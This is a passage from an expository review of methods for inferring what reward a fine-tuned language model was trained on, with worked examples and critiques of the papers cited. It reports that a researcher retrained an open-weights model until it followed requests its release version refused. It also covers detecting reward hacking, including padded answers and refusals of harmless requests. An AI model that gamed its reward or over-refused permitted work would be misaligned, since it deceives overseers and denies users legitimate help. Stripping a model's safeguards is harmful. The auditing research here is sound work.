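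### Is there a reward model inside every language model?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a bolder claim, that a powerful general-purpose reward model is already present in any language model trained to predict the next token. They call its output the endogenous reward:

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here α plays the role of β, and V(s) is α times the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit/α) over all next tokens. When the rewards for a whole response are added up, the values in between cancel, leaving

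total reward = α log π(y|x) + V(x)

For responses to the same prompt, this is the log-probability scaled by α. Applying it to the tuned model in the three-response example with α = 1 gives rewards of 0, 0.49 and 1.08, the same as when we assumed that all responses started out equally likely.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recover the true reward in absolute terms. Their theorem concerns comparisons between two responses, and it assumes that an expert wrote the training text by optimising a true reward plus an entropy bonus. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes this assumption as a requirement that the training data be near-optimal demonstrations. That is a reasonable idealisation for carefully chosen answers, but much less so for web text, where a common falsehood may be more probable than an obscure truth.

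The theorem's guarantee is also weak for long responses. It bounds the difference between the true and inferred preference probabilities by αH/2 times the largest error in any token's log-probability, where H is the number of tokens. For a 500-token response with α = 1 and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

In their main test, Li and colleagues used the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to choose the better of two responses on the RM-Bench benchmark. It was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models and 64.6% for the best alternative that needed no training. It beat the best trained model only on chat, where it scored 84.7% against 69.5%, and was behind on mathematics, code and safety. This Qwen model had already been tuned to follow instructions, so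 the result doesn't show that pretraining alone produced the reward.

The reward also changed with the instructions. Given a system prompt for an academic setting, the model chose the preferred response 77% of the time on academic questions and 53% on entertainment questions. With an entertainment prompt, it did so 30% of the time on academic questions and 72% on entertainment questions. This is useful for someone who wants an adjustable judge, but it makes it harder for an auditor to learn what a particular model's training rewarded.

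Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward and raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. They describe their results as initial. The target distribution suggests what this kind of training does. With the model's own log-probability as the reward, the target is proportional to

π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β)

So training makes likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less likely. This should help if the model's most probable answers are usually right, as may well be the case for a mathematics model that sometimes produces nonsense. But in the three-response example, A is the worst response, and with α = β = 1 its probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.66. The average true reward would fall from 0.7 to 0.45. Li and colleagues warn that the method could amplify biases in the original model.

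These results seem hard to reconcile with those of Wulfmeier and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between quality and the rewards from ordinary training. This may be partly because they compared responses across a whole validation set, where the arbitrary constant V(x) differs between prompts. Li and colleagues compared two responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancelled.

A later paper, *LC-ERD* (2026), repeats the derivation and concludes that pretraining constructs a reward reflecting the logical consistency of the data. The algebra doesn't support this, since it would also assign a reward to a model trained on shuffled words. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) comes closer to what an auditor needs. It derives a similar result for models fine-tuned on demonstrations, but measures each token's reward relative to a chosen baseline. If the baseline is the starting model's log-probability,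 the result is again the implicit reward, and the auditor still has to find the starting model.

### Undoing the fine-tuning

Someone with the fine-tuned model's weights can try to reconstruct the starting model directly. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) do this in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* for models tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by restricting how the weights can change. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but a change of rank 16 depends on only about 131,000 numbers. Developers often add the change into W before release, so users see only the sum.

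One such sum isn't enough to determine its parts, but several models tuned from the same W differ only in their low-rank changes. Horwitz and colleagues' method begins by averaging the tuned matrices as a first guess at W. It subtracts the guess from each tuned matrix and keeps the best low-rank approximation of each difference. It then subtracts these estimated changes from the tuned matrices, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats. The method requires the weights of all the tuned models, but it doesn't require training data or running the models.

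The experiments on Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, used either 12 models tuned on example conversations or eight tuned with DPO. The measure of success was the average base-10 logarithm of the squared error in the weights. With DPO, this was −22.1 for the recovered model, compared with −9.9 for a tuned model used as a guess. Small errors in the weights do not guarantee similar behaviour, so the experiments also compared the text that the recovered and original models wrote for 100 prompts. With DPO, the recovered model's text was close to the original's only when all eight models were used. The recovery took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

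This would give an auditor almost exactly the starting model that the log-ratio requires. But outsiders have nothing to average if a company releases only one tuned model, and Horwitz and colleagues leave open whether the starting model can be recovered when fine-tuning changed all the weights freely.

A cruder approach needs only one released model. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-20b, which it had trained to reason step by step and refuse dangerous requests. Within two weeks, the researcher Jack Morris had retrained it to continue ordinary text as a pretrained model would, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025). He assumed most of what the model learned in pretraining was still in its weights, so a small change might be enough. He trained a LoRA update to three layers on about 20,000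 web documents, and the update amounted to 0.3% of the model's parameters.

Morris claims to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", but not its original weights. His evidence comes from informal tests, in which the retrained model stopped reasoning step by step by default, followed instructions that OpenAI's version would refuse, and reproduced passages from three of the six books he tried. But it sometimes still behaved like a polite chatbot when a prompt looked like a conversation with an assistant. These tests can't measure the error without OpenAI's own pretrained model to compare against.

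Errors in the reconstruction would distort the inferred reward, as with any wrong starting model. If OpenAI's training made a polite reply eight times as likely and Morris's retraining only halved that probability, the log-ratio would give politeness a reward of 0.69 at β = 1 instead of 2.08. Any habit that the reconstructed model picked up from the 20,000 web documents would look like something OpenAI had penalised. The reconstruction is therefore more useful for showing what the tuned model still knows than for measuring what its training rewarded.

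### Testing where a tuned model came from

The starting model is often publicly available, so the auditor only has to identify it rather than reconstruct it. Statistical tests can help with this.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models began from separate random weights. A network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so in two independently trained models, the fifth unit of one is no more likely to resemble the fifth unit of the other than the nine-hundredth. But fine-tuning leaves the units in place. The main test therefore pairs up the most similar units of the two models and checks whether the pairs tend to have the same positions. It gives an exact p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the models were independent.

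Among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2, the test correctly identified all 69 related pairs, even though one of the models had trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. Someone could hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the hidden units, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second one that starts by aligning the units by their activity. This test also works across different architectures, but its p-values are not exact.

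Both tests require the weights of both models. Other tests make do with less:

- *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) needs only to query the two models, and relies on a tuned model's outputs staying close to its parent's. Between 90% and 95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. Since it depends on similar behaviour, heavy fine-tuning should make it less reliable.
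- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order in which the candidate starting model saw its training data. Models tend to remember later data better, and a tuned model inherits this pattern. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The candidate's developer has to disclose at least part of the order, and the test can require a lot of text from the tuned model.
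- *Stemma* (2026) needs the candidate's logits but only written replies from the tuned model, which suits an auditor facing a commercial chatbot. It assumes that the chatbot's operator does not detect the test questions and alter the answers.

With a test like these, the auditor in the earlier example could have avoided taking Gemma as the starting model for a tuned version of Llama. But the test can only assess candidates that the auditor already has, so it doesn't help if a company never released its starting model. A positive result also doesn't establish which model came first, or even that one was tuned from the other, since two models tuned separately from Llama are also related.

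A true ancestor of the finished model may still not be π₀. Developers often train a pretrained model on example answers before reinforcement learning, so π₀ is the model at the end of that intermediate stage. They may publish only the pretrained model and the finished one. A test would correctly show that these two are related, but the log-ratio between them would combine the effects of both stages. If the example answers all began with a friendly greeting, the auditor would infer a reward for greetings even if the reinforcement learning had neither rewarded nor penalized them.

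## How is a reward estimated from samples alone?

Many commercial services return text without probabilities, so an auditor may be unable to compute a log-ratio even after identifying the right starting model. The auditor can instead look for a scoring rule that distinguishes samples from the starting and tuned models. Maximum-margin IRL looks for a reward that scores the tuned model's text as far above the starting model's as possible. Contrastive IRL trains a network to predict which of several responses came from the tuned model. If the tuned model matches the target distribution, the network's scores approach the true reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt.

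### Maximum-margin IRL

Abbeel and Ng's approach assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(y), where φ(y) is a list of numbers describing the response y and w is a list of weights to be found. The expert should then earn more on average than any rival. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Find the weights, with total length at most 1, that give the expert the largest lead over its closest rival.
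2. Train a new agent on the resulting reward.
3. Add that agent to the list of rivals, and repeat until a new agent does about as well as the expert.

For a language model, every round would require another full run of reinforcement learning. Joselowitz and colleagues avoid this by comparing the tuned model's text with text from only one other model, the starting model. Their features are the numbers in a language model's internal representation of the text, and these features stay fixed while the algorithm learns the weights.

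With one rival, the best weights in step 1 are proportional to the difference between the two models' average features. Suppose that each response in the three-response example has its own feature. The inferred reward of a response is then proportional to the change in its probability, π(y|x) − π₀(y|x). At β = 1, these changes are −0.321 for A, −0.008 for B and 0.329 for C, so the gap between A and B nearly equals the gap between B and C, as in the true rewards. At β = 0.5, the changes are −0.463, −0.137 and 0.601, and the second gap is more than twice the first, although the true rewards are the same. Like the mixture-weighted log-ratio, this score depends on how much probability moved, so common responses dominate it.

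In practice, Joselowitz and colleagues fit the weights pair by pair. If x is the reward of the non-toxic text minus the reward of the toxic text, the loss is

−x if x is positive, and −2x if x is negative

A pair ranked correctly with a lead of 0.6 has a loss of −0.6, while the same pair ranked backwards has a loss of 1.2. The steeper penalty for backwards rankings is meant to make the reward more sensitive to toxic text. But the loss has no minimum. Once most pairs are in the right order, multiplying every reward by ten makes the loss ten times more negative, so the size of the rewards depends on when training stops. The usual maximum-margin loss, max(0, M − x), is zero for any lead of at least M, so increasing the lead further doesn't lower it.

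They also generated text at temperature zero, where a model picks its most probable token at every step and so gives the same response each time. This discards most of the evidence. In the three-response example at β = 1, the starting model would always answer A and the tuned model always C, so we would learn nothing about B. At β = 4, both models would always answer A, and tuning would seem to have had no effect.

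### Recovering a reward against toxicity

Joselowitz and colleagues used two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, both already trained on example conversations. They tuned the models with PPO and a KL penalty to write less toxic text. The training reward came from a classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model, and trained on the Jigsaw dataset of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic.

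The best recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 80.40% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 78.20% for the larger one. The paper's breakdown of errors on test sentences implies different accuracies. The smaller model's reward correctly classified 50% of toxic sentences and 99.2% of non-toxic ones, and the larger model's correctly classified 95.2% and 74.0%. With equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences, this gives accuracies of 74.6% and 84.6%. The two sets of figures may come from different training runs.

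These accuracies also depend on the arbitrary choice to classify a sentence as toxic if its reward is below zero. The loss uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the loss, but it could make a good classifier call every sentence non-toxic.

Something like this happened when Joselowitz and colleagues applied the method to models they had tuned poorly. The reward recovered from the smaller model classified every test sentence as non-toxic. In a set of examples, it scored both polite comments and obscene insults between 422 and 429. The large constant is harmless, but the differences between scores were useless. For example, removing an insult from one comment lowered its score from 423.79 to 422.67. The larger model's reward identified only 18.4% of toxic sentences.

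The researchers' explanation is that this tuning had hardly changed how toxic the models' text was, so there was little difference for a reward to explain. The method should not recover a strong preference against toxicity in that case, because the preference would have to come from something other than the tuning.

### How much came from the labels?

Another possible source is how the researchers chose their pairs. Joselowitz and colleagues make this choice explicit in a small demonstration. When a starting model completed sentences with adjectives, 151 of its 500 completions were toxic, 217 were non-toxic, and 132, mostly made-up words, were on neither list. After tuning, 499 were non-toxic. To infer the reward, the researchers used the tuned model's non-toxic completions as the expert's and only the toxic completions from the starting model.

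Selecting pairs like this builds in the assumption that toxicity is what matters. It also hides tuning's other effect, which was to eliminate the made-up words. The true reward disfavoured them, giving 0 for a word on neither list and about 0.5 for a non-toxic adjective. An auditor who compared all 500 completions from each model could have noticed that the made-up words had disappeared.

The main experiments also use labels. The algorithm drew batches of 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic examples from a pool of 1,500 Jigsaw sentences. If the developer had instead rewarded short answers and ignored toxicity, the algorithm would still have learned to score non-toxic text higher, because its pairs were sorted by toxicity. High accuracy on toxic comments alone therefore can't show that the reward came from the tuned model's behaviour.

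The poorly tuned models are evidence that behaviour played some part, because labels alone would have produced a good classifier from them too. But the pattern of mistakes is evidence against this. The paper's figures imply that the RoBERTa classifier misjudged 16.6% of the test sentences. A faithful copy of the training reward would repeat most of those mistakes, but the reward recovered from the larger model was right on 88% of those sentences, compared with 84% of the sentences that the classifier had judged correctly. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that the recovered reward is better at detecting some forms of toxicity. For an auditor, this is an error, because the aim was to find out what the training rewarded, including its mistakes.

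The labels could explain this result, but so could a stricter threshold. Most of the classifier's mistakes were toxic comments that it missed, and the larger model's recovered reward tends to classify comments as toxic, so a copy of the classifier with a stricter threshold would also catch some of them. The smaller model's reward corrected fewer of the mistakes, only 48%. The results seem to be partly reward inference and partly ordinary toxicity classification. A useful control would be to run the same procedure with the untuned model's text on both sides of every pair, since any accuracy that remained would have to come from the labels.

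If retraining a model on the recovered reward makes it less toxic, that doesn't show that the recovered reward matches the true one, because a toxicity classifier learned from labels would also make a model less toxic. In the 2024 version of the paper, the smaller starting model gave a toxic response to 12.38% of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set. Tuning on the true reward reduced this to 4.13%, and tuning on the recovered one reduced it to 3.49%. For the larger model, the three figures were 23.65%, 23.49% and 24.71%. The true reward barely changed the larger model's toxicity, so there was little effect for the recovered reward to reproduce. The paper describes the larger model tuned on the recovered reward as still less toxic than the starting model, which was true on the Jigsaw prompts but not on RealToxicityPrompts.

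### Different rewards from the same settings

In the 2024 version, Joselowitz and colleagues ran the algorithm repeatedly with the same settings. The accuracy of the rewards it produced ranged from below 30% to above 80% for the smaller model and from about 30% to 70% for the larger one, depending on the run and how long it had trained. They attribute the variation to non-identifiability, meaning that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

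That diagnosis seems wrong for much of it. A more likely cause is unstable training, which is unsurprising when the loss has no minimum. Rewards that lead to the same behaviour should all explain it equally well, but a reward with an accuracy below 30% on balanced data must put many pairs in the wrong order. The unknown constant can't be responsible, because moving the threshold can lower a good ranking's accuracy to 50% but no further.

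The variation is a problem for an auditor whatever its cause. The 2024 version reports its best-performing rewards and says there was no consistent pattern in which ones were best. The researchers could identify the best ones because they had a test set of labelled comments. An auditor who doesn't know what the developer rewarded has no such test set, and would have to choose among the rewards in some other way or report how much they disagree.

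*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tries to reduce this ambiguity. The method pairs each response from the tuned model with one from the starting model, so toxicity labels are optional. It uses the usual maximum-margin loss, but requires a larger margin for "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. A separate set of weights learns corrections from these pairs. The paper reports that, on models tuned against toxicity, this recovers the true reward better than standard methods, and that retraining on the recovered reward removes nearly as much toxicity as retraining on the true reward.

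Patel and colleagues also claim to prove that their method reduces non-identifiability, but the proof achieves less than it seems to. Even without their extra constraint, the reward has to score the tuned model's response at least as high as the other one in each pair. The constraint requires it to score higher by at least M. Multiplying a reward by 100 turns a lead of 0.01 into a lead of 1 without changing any rankings, so the constraint excludes only ties and rewards on too small a scale, and the scale was arbitrary anyway. They also claim, incorrectly, that the variance among the remaining rewards cannot increase when the set shrinks. If four candidate rewards score a response 0, 5, 5 and 10, excluding the two that give it a 5 doubles the variance.

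A tuned model still writes bad responses sometimes, and the starting model sometimes writes good ones. In the three-response example at β = 1, the tuned model's response is worse than the starting model's in about 15% of random pairs. A method that tries to score the tuned model's response higher in every pair will therefore be pushed away from the true reward. An auditor needs a loss that allows for these reversed pairs and uses their frequency to estimate the reward.

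### Picking out the tuned model's response

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a loss with this property for what they call contrastive inverse reinforcement learning. They draw one response from the tuned model and K from the starting model for each prompt, and train a network to pick out the tuned model's response.

To see what the network learns, consider how a perfect guesser would do it. Call the candidates y₀ to y_K, in random order. Before reading them, the guesser considers each equally likely to be the tuned model's. If candidate i is the one, the probability of drawing this particular set is

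π(yᵢ|x) × (the product of π₀(yⱼ|x) over all the other candidates)

Dividing by the product of π₀ over all the candidates, which is the same whichever one is the tuned model's, leaves only π(yᵢ|x)/π₀(yᵢ|x). By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate i is the right one is therefore

P(i) = [π(yᵢ|x)/π₀(yᵢ|x)] / Σ [π(yⱼ|x)/π₀(yⱼ|x)]

where the sum runs over all the candidates. If the tuned model matches the target distribution, each of these ratios equals exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). The starting model's probabilities have already cancelled, and Z(x) now cancels too because it is the same for every candidate:

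P(i) = exp(r(x,yᵢ)/β) / Σ exp(r(x,yⱼ)/β)

The network gives each candidate a score s(x,y), and its guess for candidate i is exp(s(x,yᵢ)) divided by the sum of exp(s(x,yⱼ)). The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the right candidate. On average, this loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the perfect guesser's, which requires

s(x,y) = r(x,y)/β + c(x)

for some constant c(x) that can differ between prompts. As with the log-ratio, this constant is the part of the reward that behaviour can't reveal.

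Suppose the candidates in the three-response example are A, A, A, B and C, with β = 1. The values of exp(r) are 1, 1, 1, 2.718 and 7.389, so the tuned model wrote C with probability 0.564, B with probability 0.207 and each A with probability 0.076.

With K = 1 there are only two candidates, and the formula reduces to

P(y₁ is the tuned model's) = σ([r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]/β)

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the tuned model's response in place of the one that a person preferred. If the candidates are A and C, the tuned model wrote C 88% of the time, so the network must score C higher by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, to match this rate. The size of the gap can be estimated because the other 12% of pairs rank A above C. Patel and colleagues offer a logistic loss of this kind as an alternative to the maximum-margin one, but they sharpen it for the failures, so the scores no longer match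 the formula.

The starting model's probabilities drop out of the calculation, but the K responses still have to be sampled from that model. If an auditor draws them from another model π₁, the network learns log π(y|x) − log π₁(y|x), which has the same error as a log-ratio that uses the wrong starting model.

One could instead train the network to classify single responses by which model wrote them. For a more general problem, Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, compare this method with choosing among several candidates. Classifying single responses is reliable only if the normalising constant is the same for every prompt, or if the scoring function is flexible enough to learn how it varies. Here, the odds that a single response came from the tuned model contain Z(x), so the network would have to learn log Z(x) as well as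 the reward. Choosing among several candidates avoids this. Ma and Collins prove that, with enough data and a scoring function that can represent the answer, this second method converges on the right distribution for any K ≥ 1. A larger K makes the estimates more precise.

### The missing β

The scores estimate r/β, not r. In their main text, Beigi and colleagues start with the correct formula for the target distribution, but when they solve it for the reward, they get the log-ratio plus log Z(x), without the β that should multiply both terms. Their proof in the appendix omits β from the start. If β was 0.1, a true gap of 1 between two responses appears as a gap of 10 in the scores.

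The slip does not affect measures of correlation, which stay the same when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, but it does affect retraining. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the learned scores are 0, 2 and 4. Someone who uses them as rewards and keeps β at 0.5 divides by β a second time, and the new target gives C a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.80. To avoid this, one can either multiply the scores by the original β or retrain with β = 1. The second option doesn't require knowing the original β.

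Having only samples creates two further limits. First, a network can't learn about behaviour that the samples don't contain. In 50,000 responses from the tuned model, an auditor would probably see no examples of a behaviour that occurs once in a million. Second, if the two models are far apart, the guessing becomes too easy. Suppose that a tuned response usually leads by 10 in score. A network that overestimates the lead as 15 guesses almost equally well, because one with the correct lead would already be wrong only about once in 22,000 pairs. The data then show which features distinguish the models, but provide little information about how large the gaps are.

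### Testing the method on known rewards

Beigi and colleagues tested the method by tuning Llama-2-7B on five existing reward models and then trying to recover each one from samples. They used 50,000 prompts, with K = 4 and a scoring network of 98 million parameters. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 meaning they are identical. Pairwise accuracy is how often the recovered and true rewards were higher for the same response in a pair.

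| Reward model | Spearman correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% |

The paper's introduction claims a correlation of at least 0.89 in all configurations, but only Ultra-RM reached that. The results are still strong, and 89–93% of the responses in the recovered reward's top tenth, which matter most for finding exploits, were also in the true reward's top tenth. No toxicity labels or similar information went into the pairs, so the objection to the Pythia experiments doesn't apply.

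The samples don't determine the constant c(x), which can differ between prompts. If Beigi and colleagues ranked responses to many prompts together, some of the agreement must therefore come from the network's tendency to score similar text similarly.

The correlation for the main configuration fell from 0.89 to 0.79 with only 5,000 prompts, but doubling the number from 50,000 to 100,000 did not improve it. Changing K made less difference. The correlation was 0.86 at K = 1 and 0.90 at K = 16, although training at K = 16 took almost four times as long as at K = 4. A commercial chatbot's operator might well notice 50,000 queries, but that is a modest number for an auditor who has permission.

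### Retraining on the recovered reward

A recovered reward can agree with the true one on most responses and still train a new model badly if it is wrong about the unusual responses that training pushes the model towards. So Beigi and colleagues also trained the starting model on the recovered reward and compared the result with the original tuned model. They included two alternatives that don't use the recovered reward, imitating the tuned model's responses and running DPO with those responses as the preferred ones. GPT-4 judged which model's responses were better.

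| Model | KL divergence from the tuned model | True reward | Comparisons won against the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Training on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Tuned model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Training on the recovered reward achieved 94% of the original increase in true reward. (The text gives 96–99%.) But it removed only about half of the KL divergence, so the new model's distribution over responses still differs noticeably from the tuned model's. The first result matters more to an auditor who wants to know what training favoured, though the remaining difference would disappoint someone who hoped to reproduce the tuned model. Beigi and colleagues used the same PPO settings for both runs, so the missing β may account for some of the difference, unless they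 rescaled the scores.

DPO did slightly better on every measure, as expected. Its loss is the contrastive loss with K = 1 and DPO's implicit reward as the score. If DPO's β is 1, the tuned model itself minimises this loss, whatever β the developer originally used. DPO therefore trains directly toward the tuned model, while the recovered reward needs a second round of reinforcement learning to produce a model. The reason to prefer contrastive IRL is that it produces a separate scoring network that can be analysed.

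Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that if 0.0458 nats were the divergence for whole responses, switching from the tuned model to the starting one could change a win rate by at most √(0.0458/2), or 15 percentage points, but the table shows a change of 32 points. The figures may be averages per token, in which case the models could be many nats apart over a long response. The paper also gives the same divergences as 0.21 in one place and 0.021 in another, so only the comparisons within this table seem safe to use.

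### Taking the reward apart

Even when a network scores responses accurately, the scores alone don't show which properties of a response affect them. Beigi and colleagues break the score into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal numbers as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, or feature, ideally corresponds to something recognisable in the text, such as a refusal.

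The breakdown works because the scoring network's last step is a weighted sum of its internal numbers. If those numbers are approximately a sum of features, the reward is approximately a sum of one contribution from each feature:

reward ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + constant

Here fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present in a response, and ωᵢ is how much the reward changes per unit of fᵢ. Training penalises the autoencoder for errors in the internal numbers, with an extra penalty for errors that change the reward. To name a feature, Beigi and colleagues collect the 100 passages in which it is strongest and ask GPT-4o to summarise what those passages have in common.

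The method uses the features to look for reward hacking in three settings. In the first, the training reward is an imperfect copy of a "gold" reward, and hacking means that the copy's score rises without a matching rise in the gold score. In the second, the model has learned to write excessively long responses, and in the third, it has learned to refuse harmless requests. The method needs a set of responses already identified as hacked, typically 100 to 500. It compares each feature's average contribution on these responses with its usual contribution, and flags the feature if the hacked average is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, if restating the question usually contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but averages 0.5 in hacked responses, the method flags it because 0.5 is three standard deviations above normal.

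For excessive length, the method flagged 22 features, including eight for wordy elaboration, six for repetition and five for unnecessary caveats. For excessive refusal, it flagged 19, covering refusal phrases, hedging and appeals to safety. Beigi and colleagues say that the method found these patterns without being told what to look for. This is true of the individual features, but the hacked examples had already directed the method towards long answers or refusals.

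The total contribution of the flagged features then serves as a detector for new hacked responses. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hacked response a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Setting | Training reward | Simple rule, such as length | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect copy of a gold reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
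| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The paper's introduction also claims that the features detect hacked responses with a precision above 90%, meaning that over 90% of the responses they flag are hacked, but none of the paper's tables contains this figure. The closest measure, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was between 0.78 and 0.84. The comparison is also a little unfair, because neither alternative used the labelled hacked examples. Comparing the features with a classifier trained directly on those examples would better test whether recovering the reward helps.

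Beigi and colleagues then tried to repair the models by retraining them on the reward without the flagged features, on a reward that penalises those features, or with a cap on how much the features could contribute. They also tried a method that needs less compute, which was to sample 16 responses per prompt and train on the one that scored best on the corrected reward. Penalising the features worked best overall. It reduced the difference between the imperfect reward and the gold reward from 1.86 to 0.41 and raised the gold reward from 3.52 to 4.38. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. With the best of five existing remedies, the difference was 1.08 and the model refused 14.5% of harmless requests.

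The repairs are better evidence of what the features represent than the names are. GPT-4o can find a plausible description for almost any 100 passages, but penalising the flagged features should not have reduced the hacking so much if they had nothing to do with it. The repairs do not show that the method would discover a problem nobody had anticipated, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on already knowing what hacking looks like. OpenAI had no labelled set of goblin answers before it noticed the goblins. An auditor in that position could still read the features with the largest positive weights and might find one for mythical creatures, if the creatures appeared often enough in the samples for the autoencoder to learn a separate feature for them.

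## How can an auditor tell how uncertain the estimate is?

An auditor can't tell from a single recovered reward how far to trust it. The rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered varied widely between runs with the same settings, which someone who ran the algorithm only once would not have seen. Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every candidate reward instead of returning just one. If all the likely candidates give a response about the same reward, that reward is fairly certain, provided the method's assumptions hold.

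### Giving every reward a probability

Suppose an auditor knows the starting probabilities in the three-response example and that β = 1. The rewards of A, B and C are either 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 0 and 2, and the auditor initially considers both sets equally likely. The target distribution gives B a probability of 0.292 with the first set and 0.132 with the second. If the tuned model answers B, the probability of the first set rises from 50% to 69%. If it then answers C, which is a little more likely with the second set, the probability of the first set falls to 64%.

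Ramachandran and Amir worked this out for agents that act over many steps in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They assume that the probability of an action grows exponentially with the total reward it can lead to, and grows faster for more competent agents. The observer also has to choose a prior, such as a uniform one if they know nothing about the task, or a bell curve centred on zero if most situations in the task earn almost nothing.

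Ramachandran and Amir keep the whole distribution over possible rewards because it often has several peaks. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a place where its next move takes it at random to one of three states, so it may value any of the three. Reporting only the most probable reward would leave out the other two explanations. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's original algorithm does this, using a prior that favours rewards near zero.

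Someone who has to act on a single reward should use the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best behaviour for this average also has the lowest expected loss over all the candidates. This also holds with a KL penalty and a known β, because a given model's penalised score is a linear function of the rewards. But the average can mislead an auditor. If half the candidates give goblins a reward of 1 and the other half give −1, the average is zero, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that training ignored goblins.

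In tests on made-up tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of the distribution over rewards was closer to the true reward than the result of Ng and Russell's algorithm, even though the agents fell short of the best behaviour. The method explores the distribution by taking a random walk through possible rewards and tracking the best behaviour for each. With a language model, each step could require a new round of reinforcement learning.

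### The Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues avoid this cost by comparing samples from the tuned and starting models. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(y), as in Abbeel and Ng's work. The features are a language model's internal numbers, averaged over the response and rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They stay fixed, so only the weights are uncertain. The method works as follows:

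1. Give each weight a prior in the form of a bell curve centred on zero.
2. Draw one response to each prompt from each model. The probability that y₁ is the tuned model's response is σ(α w·[φ(y₁) − φ(y₂)]), where α is a fixed constant. With α = 1, this logistic comparison estimates r/β if the true reward really is a weighted sum of the features.
3. Approximate the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight, using variational inference. This is called a mean-field approximation, and it ignores any correlation between the weights.
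4. Divide the pairs into five equal rounds, and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

The original experiments used six models with 70 million to one billion parameters, from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families. Bou and colleagues tuned them with PPO and a KL penalty to write less toxic continuations of about 20 tokens. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, and the training reward was a RoBERTa toxicity classifier. The version that Bou and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026 adds a task in which the training reward scored helpfulness, and the experiments now extend to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model:

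| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the tuned model's response scored higher | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy on single responses (AUROC) | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

Even the true reward would get some pairs wrong, because the tuned model sometimes writes the worse response. We therefore can't tell from the first row how much improvement was possible.

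The method also divides the uncertainty in a prediction into noise and uncertainty about the weights, which the paper calls aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the predicted chance that a response is toxic is 50%. If every likely set of weights gives 50%, the response is a borderline case and more data won't help. If half of them give 90% and the other half 10%, more data could reduce the uncertainty. The total uncertainty, measured by entropy, is 0.693 nats in both cases. In the first case, all of it is noise. In the second, the prediction from each set of weights has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the remaining 0.368 comes from uncertainty about the weights.

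For single responses, the average total uncertainty fell only from about 0.64 to 0.57 over the five rounds. Bou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining uncertainty to borderline text.

### What a narrowing posterior shows

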